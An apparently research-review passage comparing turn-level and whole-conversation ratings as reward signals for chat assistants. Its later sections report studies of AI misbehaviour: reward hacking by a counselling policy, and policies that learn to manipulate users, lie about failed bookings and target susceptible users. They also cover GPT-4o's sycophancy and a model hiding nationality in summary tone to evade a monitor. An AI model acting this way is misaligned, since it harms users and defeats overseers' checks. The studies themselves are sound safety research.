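The last two columns avoid this problem because the same worker judged the same conversation both ways. There the final rating favoured the expected winner more strongly in all three match-ups, and it did so again when the workers judged how human or how interesting the chatbot was, making nine comparisons out of nine. This is the study's best evidence for conversation-level labels. However, the workers gave their final rating after judging every reply, which may have made them more attentive than an ordinary user. Final ratings also varied more than the other measures when the researchers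 split the data into batches.

For the smaller model, whole-conversation methods did slightly better, which fits the idea that subtle differences take several turns to show. But the evidence is weak, because the 49% figure comes from about 40 conversations and chance alone could move it by some 16 points either way. Only turn-by-turn choices could show that the larger chatbot did very badly on its first reply, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the small one.

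All these percentages measure how well a method picks the chatbot the researchers already believed was better, not what users want. In the first row, for example, raters who saw two chatbots' output side by side strongly favoured the longer replies, while those who saw one chatbot at a time barely did. Users normally see one reply at a time, so they may care much less about length than the side-by-side figures suggest. A reward model trained on side-by-side choices would learn the stronger preference for length.

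### Participants and readers

In voice conversations, the people who took part gave very different ratings from those who only read the transcripts. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) quantified the 2021 finding that average turn ratings track readers' conversation ratings but not the participants' own. People talked to a chatbot through Amazon's Alexa and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. An annotator later read the transcript, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and rated the conversation on the same scale. A classifier also estimated from the recording how positive or negative each of the user's utterances was.

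| Average over the conversation | Correlation with the reader's rating | Correlation with the participant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's labels of the replies | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment of the user's utterances | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.50 means that the reply labels account for about a quarter of the variation in the readers' conversation ratings. They account for less than 3% of the variation in the participants' ratings. The first figure probably overstates the relationship, because the same annotators labelled the replies and rated the conversations, so it partly measures their own consistency.

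Ghazarian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap besides the participants' weaker memory of the conversation. The readers had only the transcript, so they missed the tone of voice. People also use five-point scales differently. But the participants' ratings aren't simply noise, since they correlate with the users' own sentiment at 0.38. They seem to contain information about the experience that a careful reader doesn't get from the text.

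People who take part in a conversation don't always judge it better than outside readers. The traveller would probably be pleased with the plan that sends her to the closed museum, but a reader who knew the museum's opening hours would reject it. The reader's rating is better evidence of whether the advice was right, though hers is better evidence of whether she enjoyed the conversation.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows a smaller gap between readers and users in text conversations. The benchmark uses 800 pairs of replies from the logs of a large Chinese assistant, and in each pair the user's behaviour indicated which reply they preferred. Ten annotators who read the pairs agreed with the user 82.7% of the time. The pairs had already passed a human check, which may have removed some disagreements.

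One thing a reader lacks is knowledge of the user. Hong and colleagues gave their best reward model a short profile of each user, with details such as age group, schooling and how heavily the person uses AI. The model's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9%. It rose from 62.0% to 76.0% on pairs where the preferred reply matched the user's style, but did not change on pairs that depended on recognising the user's present state or inferring an unstated need. A reader can often infer what a user needs from the conversation, but preferences such as a liking for long answers seem harder to infer.

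### How much a rater has seen

Raters who see less of a conversation tend to judge the assistant's replies more generously. *Context Does Matter* (2024) varied how much of the earlier dialogue crowdworkers saw before they labelled a reply from a task-oriented assistant. Those who saw none of it were more likely to call the reply relevant, because they made assumptions about what the user had asked and had no evidence that the reply was irrelevant. For example, they could not easily tell whether a recommended film had already come up. Some turn-level datasets may therefore look unreliable because their raters saw too little of the conversation, and the remedy is to show them more.

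Raters who see a whole conversation tend to give later replies more weight. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* used a linear regression to predict each worker's final rating from the same worker's judgements of the six replies, and later replies generally got larger coefficients. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* also found that later turns had more effect. Psychologists have long known that people give extra weight to what they encountered last, especially when they judge immediately.

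Whether the greater weight on later replies is a bias depends on the conversation. The last reply to the traveller contains the plan she will use on Monday, so it should count for more than a remark about museums at turn 2. In a counselling session, a clumsy remark near the start might do more lasting harm than a weak ending, and a rating dominated by the last few minutes would understate that harm. The regression shows only that later replies predict the rating better, not whether raters are biased towards them or those replies matter more.

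### Labels as training data

The studies so far used ratings to evaluate chatbots, but *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected them to train judges. Its dataset has 32,459 sets of human judgements on conversations that mix text and images. Annotators scored each reply on four qualities, such as whether it fitted the context, and then the whole conversation on five, such as completeness and awareness of earlier turns.

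Agreement between annotators averaged 84.8% on the four turn-level qualities and 82.2% on the five conversation-level ones. This difference is smaller than is often assumed, perhaps partly because the annotators had just scored every reply when they rated the whole conversation. When they also had to write down their reasons, agreement on whether a conversation covered the crucial steps rose from 83.7% to 88.3%.

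Chen and colleagues then trained judge models on each kind of label. Modelling turn-level preferences predicted human judgements better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly. A judge trained on one kind of label could also predict the other, and going from conversation labels to turn labels was consistently easier than the reverse. They attribute this to overall preferences being more stable, while preferences about a single turn depend on the context. A simpler explanation may be that annotators agreed slightly more on turn labels, which made those labels easier to predict.

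AI models wrote both sides of the conversations in *INTERMT*, so the annotators were rating conversations they had only read. The result is good evidence that turn-level labels teach a judge what readers prefer, but it doesn't show whether they also teach it what participants prefer.

AI judges were a poor substitute for either kind of human label in this setting. In the configurations Chen and colleagues tested, scores from models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had an average correlation with human scores of 0.18 to 0.24 for replies and 0.09 to 0.19 for whole conversations. When the models chose the better of two candidates, they agreed with people only 50% to 55% of the time at both levels, which is close to chance. These are 2025 models judging mixtures of text and images, so the results are weak evidence about current judges on plain text.

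Hong and colleagues compared training signals that come from ordinary use of an assistant. A user can regenerate a reply, which the researchers take to mean that she preferred the new one. She can also choose between two replies shown side by side, or like or dislike a single reply. The table shows how often each reward model picked the user's preferred reply in the 800 test pairs.

| Type of reward model | Training signal | Accuracy |
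|---|---|---|
| Scores one reply as liked or disliked | Likes and dislikes | 52.8% |
| Scores each reply, Bradley-Terry loss | Regenerations | 59.5% |
| Scores each reply, Bradley-Terry loss | Side-by-side choices | 61.4% |
| Reads both replies and picks one | Regenerations | 76.9% |

The comparison is unfair to likes, which look almost useless in it. The model trained on likes works differently from the others, and the test pairs come from regenerations and side-by-side choices, the same signals the other models trained on. Only the two Bradley-Terry models allow a fair comparison between signals, and the 1.9-point gap between them could be due to chance on 800 pairs. The type of reward model mattered far more. With the same regeneration data, a model that reads both replies together did 17 points better than one that scores them separately. Regenerations are also an imperfect sign of preference,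 since a user may regenerate a reply out of curiosity and then go back to the first one.

All of these signals concern single replies. Hong and colleagues tested whether judging whole conversations would rank assistants differently. They had seven assistants talk to a simulated user, then used the same reward model to compare their replies and their complete conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, though some agreement was to be expected because one model judged both.

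Neither ranking predicted how often the simulated user would give up. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fifth on single replies and third on whole conversations, but the simulated user abandoned it in 4.7% of conversations, more than twice as often as any other assistant. Its share of resolved conversations was about average. If real users behave similarly, developers who care about people giving up have to measure it separately from either kind of rating.

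### Raters can't see the future

A rater who compares two replies doesn't know what either will lead to. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied emotional support and persuading people to donate to charity. They simulated how conversations would continue from alternative replies and preferred the reply that more often led to the desired ending, such as the user expressing all her negative feelings or agreeing to donate. Two annotators then judged 160 of these pairs of replies for each task without seeing the continuations.

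The annotators agreed fairly well with the simulation, with a kappa of 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuasion. Where they differed, the annotators often called the pair a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people can't anticipate how the conversation will develop. That is plausible, but some of the ties may be correct, because chance can give two equally good replies different simulation scores, as with CollabLLM's three simulations per reply.

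Waiting until the end of the conversation removes part of this problem because the rater then knows how the exchange went, but she still doesn't know whether the advice works. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. Participants needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see the specifications. After asking about features and prices, participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep the product or return it.

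The 200 participants used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. One was trained on judgements made straight after the conversation, the other on judgements made after the judge saw a simulated outcome. True utility in the table is −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Judgements used in training | Rating at the end | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regretted the purchase |
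|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Made after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings at the end of the conversation were practically the same, so a developer who relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. Participants rated whole conversations, which avoids most of the weaknesses discussed above, but they were still predicting whether the product would suit them, using information the assistant had supplied. In one simulated shopping conversation, an assistant trained on immediate judgements claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. For the version in the first row, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility.

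They describe the difference with two averages of the user's eventual utility U:

V_foresight = E[ U | what the user believes after the conversation ]

V_hindsight = E[ U | outcomes simulated without reading the conversation ]

The assistant can raise V_foresight by changing what the user believes, whether or not the belief is true. It can't raise V_hindsight this way, because the outcomes are simulated by a separate world model that is not given the conversation.

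Suppose a Monday at the museum is worth 1 to the traveller, a Monday at a closed door is worth 0, and the street market plan is worth 0.9. After reading the reply that recommends the closed museum, she is 95% sure it will be open, so she values that plan at 0.95 and rates it above the market. A world model that has learned only that many museums close on Mondays might put the chance that this one is open at 50%, whatever the assistant told her. It would then value the museum plan at 0.5, below the market's 0.9. The world model can therefore rank the plans correctly without having the right opening hours. But if it made the same mistake as the assistant, it would also rank the museum plan first.

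The shopping study is a favourable setting for the method. Its outcomes are simple to simulate, since the product either has the feature or doesn't. The results of advice about a career or an illness may take years to appear and have many other causes. Participants also picked their questions from a short menu, and the assistant's answers were written in advance. An AI model supplied both the simulated outcomes and the judgements used in training. Ratings given after the outcome also add a new kind of noise, because a traveller whose market visit ends in heavy rain may blame the assistant for the weather.

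More conversations with the same assistant don't necessarily help people judge it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered hard questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and answered again. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The researchers had picked questions on which people did no better than chance, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. On subjects they know well, people can sometimes tell on their own when an assistant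 is wrong.

Ratings from actual use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confidently declaring that the user's partner was manipulative. Users rated these conversations higher than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's moral verdicts or on messages it had scripted for them, and these users often expressed regret. The paper adds that someone who regrets following the advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Ratings made inside the conversation may therefore miss many of the most important complaints.

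Dislikes also miss factual errors that users don't notice. Hong and colleagues built their 1,000 main test cases from conversations in which users had given negative feedback. Only 6.8% of the cases involved factual errors, while wordiness, misunderstood requests and unfinished tasks made up 63.8%. Factual errors may really be that rare, but users often can't tell when a reply is false, even though they can see when it is too long.

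### Matching the label to the purpose

Whether to rate single replies or whole conversations depends on what the developer wants to learn and whether the rater can know it.

| Purpose | Most suitable label | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among replies to the same history | Side-by-side choice by someone who has read the whole history | Overstates differences, such as length, that users seldom notice |
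| Finding the reply that went wrong | Judgement of each reply against a stated requirement | The rater needs the facts and the list of requirements |
| Comparing assistants for extended use | Participants' ratings of whole conversations | Noisy, weighted towards the end, and open to flattery |
| Judging advice that the user will act on | Rating or behaviour after the outcome | Slow, scarce, and affected by luck |

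Turn-level labels are still the sensible starting point for most reward models, because developers can collect enough of them to train on and use them to identify the reply at fault. Conversation-level ratings are more useful for checking the result. If an assistant wins most side-by-side choices but users rate their conversations with it no higher, the turn-level labels are probably missing something. A smaller number of ratings made after the outcome is known could then show whether users were right to be satisfied.

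No study yet seems to have made the comparisons needed to tell how much each kind of rating is worth. In the Alexa study, both participants and readers gave ratings, but the participants rated only whole conversations. *INTERMT* has ratings of single replies and of whole conversations, but only from readers. *RLHS* has participants and outcomes but no ratings of single replies. A direct test would have users rate each reply as it arrives, the conversation when it ends, and the advice after they have acted on it, while readers rate the same replies and conversations. Rating every reply may change how users rate the whole conversation, so half of them should skip the single-reply ratings.

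Researchers could then spend the same amount on each kind of label, train a reward model on each, and see which model best predicts the later ratings in new conversations. The test would need about 1,200 conversations for each kind of label to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 with those ratings from one of 0.3 if the samples are separate, and somewhat fewer if all the labels come from the same conversations.

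## What does a policy learn when it is rewarded for the whole conversation?

Whichever ratings a developer collects, the policy learns whatever raises the score. Rewarding single replies can favour replies that please the user now but cause her problems later, as the closed-museum plan does. When the whole conversation is rewarded, any problem that appears before it ends lowers the policy's reward. But training then also optimises the user's later messages and ratings, which the assistant's own replies influence. A policy can get a higher total by giving her a better plan or by lowering the standard she judges plans by.

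### When it pays to change the user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the second risk with a user called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. After n steps of conspiracy theories, the total is

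−100 + 100 · (n − 1),

which is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system optimised over one step leaves him alone, and a system optimised over three or more converts him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where one irreversible action changes the user's standards. If the system can get more reward per step after the change than it ever could before, making the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the system loses reward once to make the change and gains from it at every later step.

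People are harder to persuade than Bob, but an assistant's wording can have lasting effects on them. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that framing a message with authority, urgency or social proof changed how much users complied with it on comparable tasks. Some of the effect on behaviour remained a week later.

Shortening the horizon doesn't remove the problem. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust, which a longer horizon would count. If every step is instead scored by the user's original preferences, and Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the best policy keeps him believing them and draws him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either could still reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often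 the only acceptable policy. Banning all influence would also defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy assistant.

### Reward hacking over several turns

A policy can also raise its score without changing the user, by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. This is called reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tested whether multi-turn training prevents it. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, acts as a counsellor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. In the multi-turn runs, the policy continues a recorded conversation for up to four replies while another language model plays the patient. The reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and every reply receives the average score as its reward.

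There was some reason to expect that rewarding the whole conversation would help. In single-turn training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. A reward model that reads the policy's earlier replies could detect this repetition and score it lower.

The researchers checked the policy against an outside test, *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), in which the policy talks to simulated patients and an LLM judge rates each whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the average of four psychologists' ratings, while the individual psychologists' correlations with the average of the others ranged from 0.16 to 0.40. The judge therefore agrees with the experts about as well as a typical expert does, but the experts agree only loosely with each other.

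In the multi-turn run with the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, just as in single-turn training. The policy picked up some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once or building a choice of answers into a question. Its other habits included repeating the patient's details back to them and closing with a stock question asking whether there was anything else to discuss. Averaging gives the policy no reason to drop such habits, since a bonus earned in every reply remains in the average. The average also includes each history's constant, whose effect the study didn't measure separately.

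### Penalties written during training

The study's remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties as the policy develops bad habits.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent samples from the policy along with their scores. It looks for a habit that makes replies worse but appears in those the reward model prefers.
2. It describes the habit in a sentence or two. The habit must appear in replies to at least two different prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty.
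3. A smaller model checks every new reply against all the active penalties.
4. A penalty expires when none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The reward for a single reply becomes

r(h, a) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the reply triggers).

The table shows the results of single-turn training for counselling and for a second task, writing short stories. The second task has its own reward model and a quality test scored out of 100. "Late" means the average over steps 150 to 200 of a 200-step run.

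| Task and reward | Best quality score | Late quality score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the lower reward-model score wrote better replies. When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, over 90% of its counselling replies showed at least one of the listed habits, with an average of more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two after training with penalties. Without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

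Stopping at the best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point gap in counselling. About half of the gap comes from one of the five MindEval criteria, which covers natural wording and repeated phrases, the faults that the penalties mainly target. The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the test patients and judged the conversations. Two other judges found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 on the same conversations, so the result doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge. But each counselling method had only one training run.

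The researchers tried to make penalties unnecessary by improving the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each matching a good reply with one that showed the listed habits. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on test pairs (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy hacked it too. Most of the policy's habits were new this time, although asking several questions at once came back.

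In the multi-turn run, the MindEval score stayed high with penalties, although the study shows this comparison only as curves. In this run, a conversation is penalized once for each habit, whether the habit appears in one reply or in all four. Suppose a habit adds 0.3 to a reply's score. Using it in one reply raises the conversation's average by 0.075 but incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the policy scores higher by avoiding it. After the first use, however, each further use in that conversation adds 0.075 with no further penalty.

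The penalties also miss some faults, because the instructions for writing them require that a judge be able to recognise the fault in a single reply, given the conversation before it. Stacked questions meet this requirement, but a strategy spread over several harmless-looking replies would not.

### Learning which users to exploit

The clearest experiments on steering users come from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, the updated policy held new conversations and trained on the new ratings. There were four settings:

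- In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as returning to drugs.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation gave those who did a good experience.
- In political chats, users revealed their opinions in their questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The policy encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, played down risks, and agreed with extreme views.

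In a second experiment on the therapy chats, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the policy could infer which ones from descriptions of their character. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the policy learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. This maximizes the average reward if harmful encouragement gets 1 from susceptible users and 0 from the rest, while good advice gets the reverse. Good advice for everyone then averages 0.98, harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, and a policy that tells the users apart averages 1. A developer watching the average would see a small improvement when a policy that gave everyone good advice began to harm the susceptible users.

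The obvious safeguards had limited success. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

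The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm, so the results show what behaviour training can produce, not how often it would arise with real users. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short runs. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

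### What real users' ratings have done

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

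The tests before release didn't catch the problem. Scores on fixed test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is consistent with the risk of rewarding replies that please users in the moment, but OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unknown how much the ratings alone contributed.

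Later data from Anthropic's Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* found above-average ratings for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also above average for conversations with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The same study tested whether a reward model passes this preference on. The researchers built 360 conversations likely to draw out replies of this kind, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of 32 replies in each. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model had not simply copied the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't counteract it either. Reinforcement learning can optimize a score more strongly than choosing among 32 replies does, so a slight preference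 in the reward model could still matter during training.

Some users may also give misleading ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to make a model trained on it spread false information, even when the attackers can only rate the model's outputs.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI didn't attribute this to rewards. Training rarely covering such long histories is plausibly a contributing cause. Testing safety only on short conversations would miss the failure.

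A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The figures are from internal tests of deliberately difficult cases. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the safeguards still fail.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

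One proposal tries to keep the benefits of looking ahead without rewarding the policy for what its replies do to the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, separate two things that ordinary reinforcement learning combines. Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that actually follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it with

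r_MONA = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer who judges how useful the step is likely to be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what happens next, and rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones.

Suppose the traveller asks for her Monday plan and the policy considers three replies. It can write the plan at once, ask whether her 800-euro budget includes her train fare, or write the plan and falsely add that the city has little to offer on Mondays, so that its later suggestions seem better.

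| Reply | Her rating now | Her later ratings, added up | Overseer's approval | Total of her ratings | MONA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at once | 7 | 12 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Question about the fare | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Plan with lowered expectations | 5 | 18 | −3 | 23 | 2 |

The plan gets her highest immediate rating, but lowering her expectations gets the highest total across her ratings. Under MONA, the question gets the highest reward, because the overseer can see that it will help and sees no good reason for the false remark.

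Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks, none of them a conversation with a user. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which even a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from whether the reward for the program also counted towards the step of writing the tests.

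In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. In the third task, a simple grid game, a short-sighted agent with overseer approval pushed one block into a hole as intended, while an agent trained over a longer horizon learned to block a camera and score twice.

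The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because the frozen copy responded to the tone of the summary too. Methods that score a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation can have a similar problem. If the simulated user responds to pressure or flattery, those tactics look valuable and the training rewards them.

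The main objection is that a policy trained this way can learn only strategies whose benefits the overseer can foresee. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Raters are also poor at predicting where a reply will lead in a conversation, so they could undervalue a good question whose benefit appears only several turns later.

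Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They argue that when a reward is imperfect, a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which. They add that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so the policy can still find plans the overseer would not have thought of. During training, the overseer can spend far longer on an approval than a user would wait for a reply, and can consult a research team or a prediction market. In the grid game, even noisy approval worked when training also counted rewards from a few steps ahead, although counting rewards from too far ahead brought the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacking.

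This argument is more convincing for some conversations than others. An overseer can easily see why a question about the train fare is useful, but may not know whether a gentle or a blunt answer will help a distressed user more. Letting the assistant explain the purpose of its reply could help the overseer, though Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also gives the policy a chance to persuade the overseer rather than help them.

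MONA also can't fix faults that are rewarded within a single reply, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because removing credit for later turns doesn't change that reward. Rating advice after a simulated outcome, as in the shopping study, does target flattery, but Farquhar and colleagues see a danger in putting outcomes back into the reward. If the simulated customer's choices depend on what the assistant said, a policy could learn to steer those choices in ways the raters don't notice.
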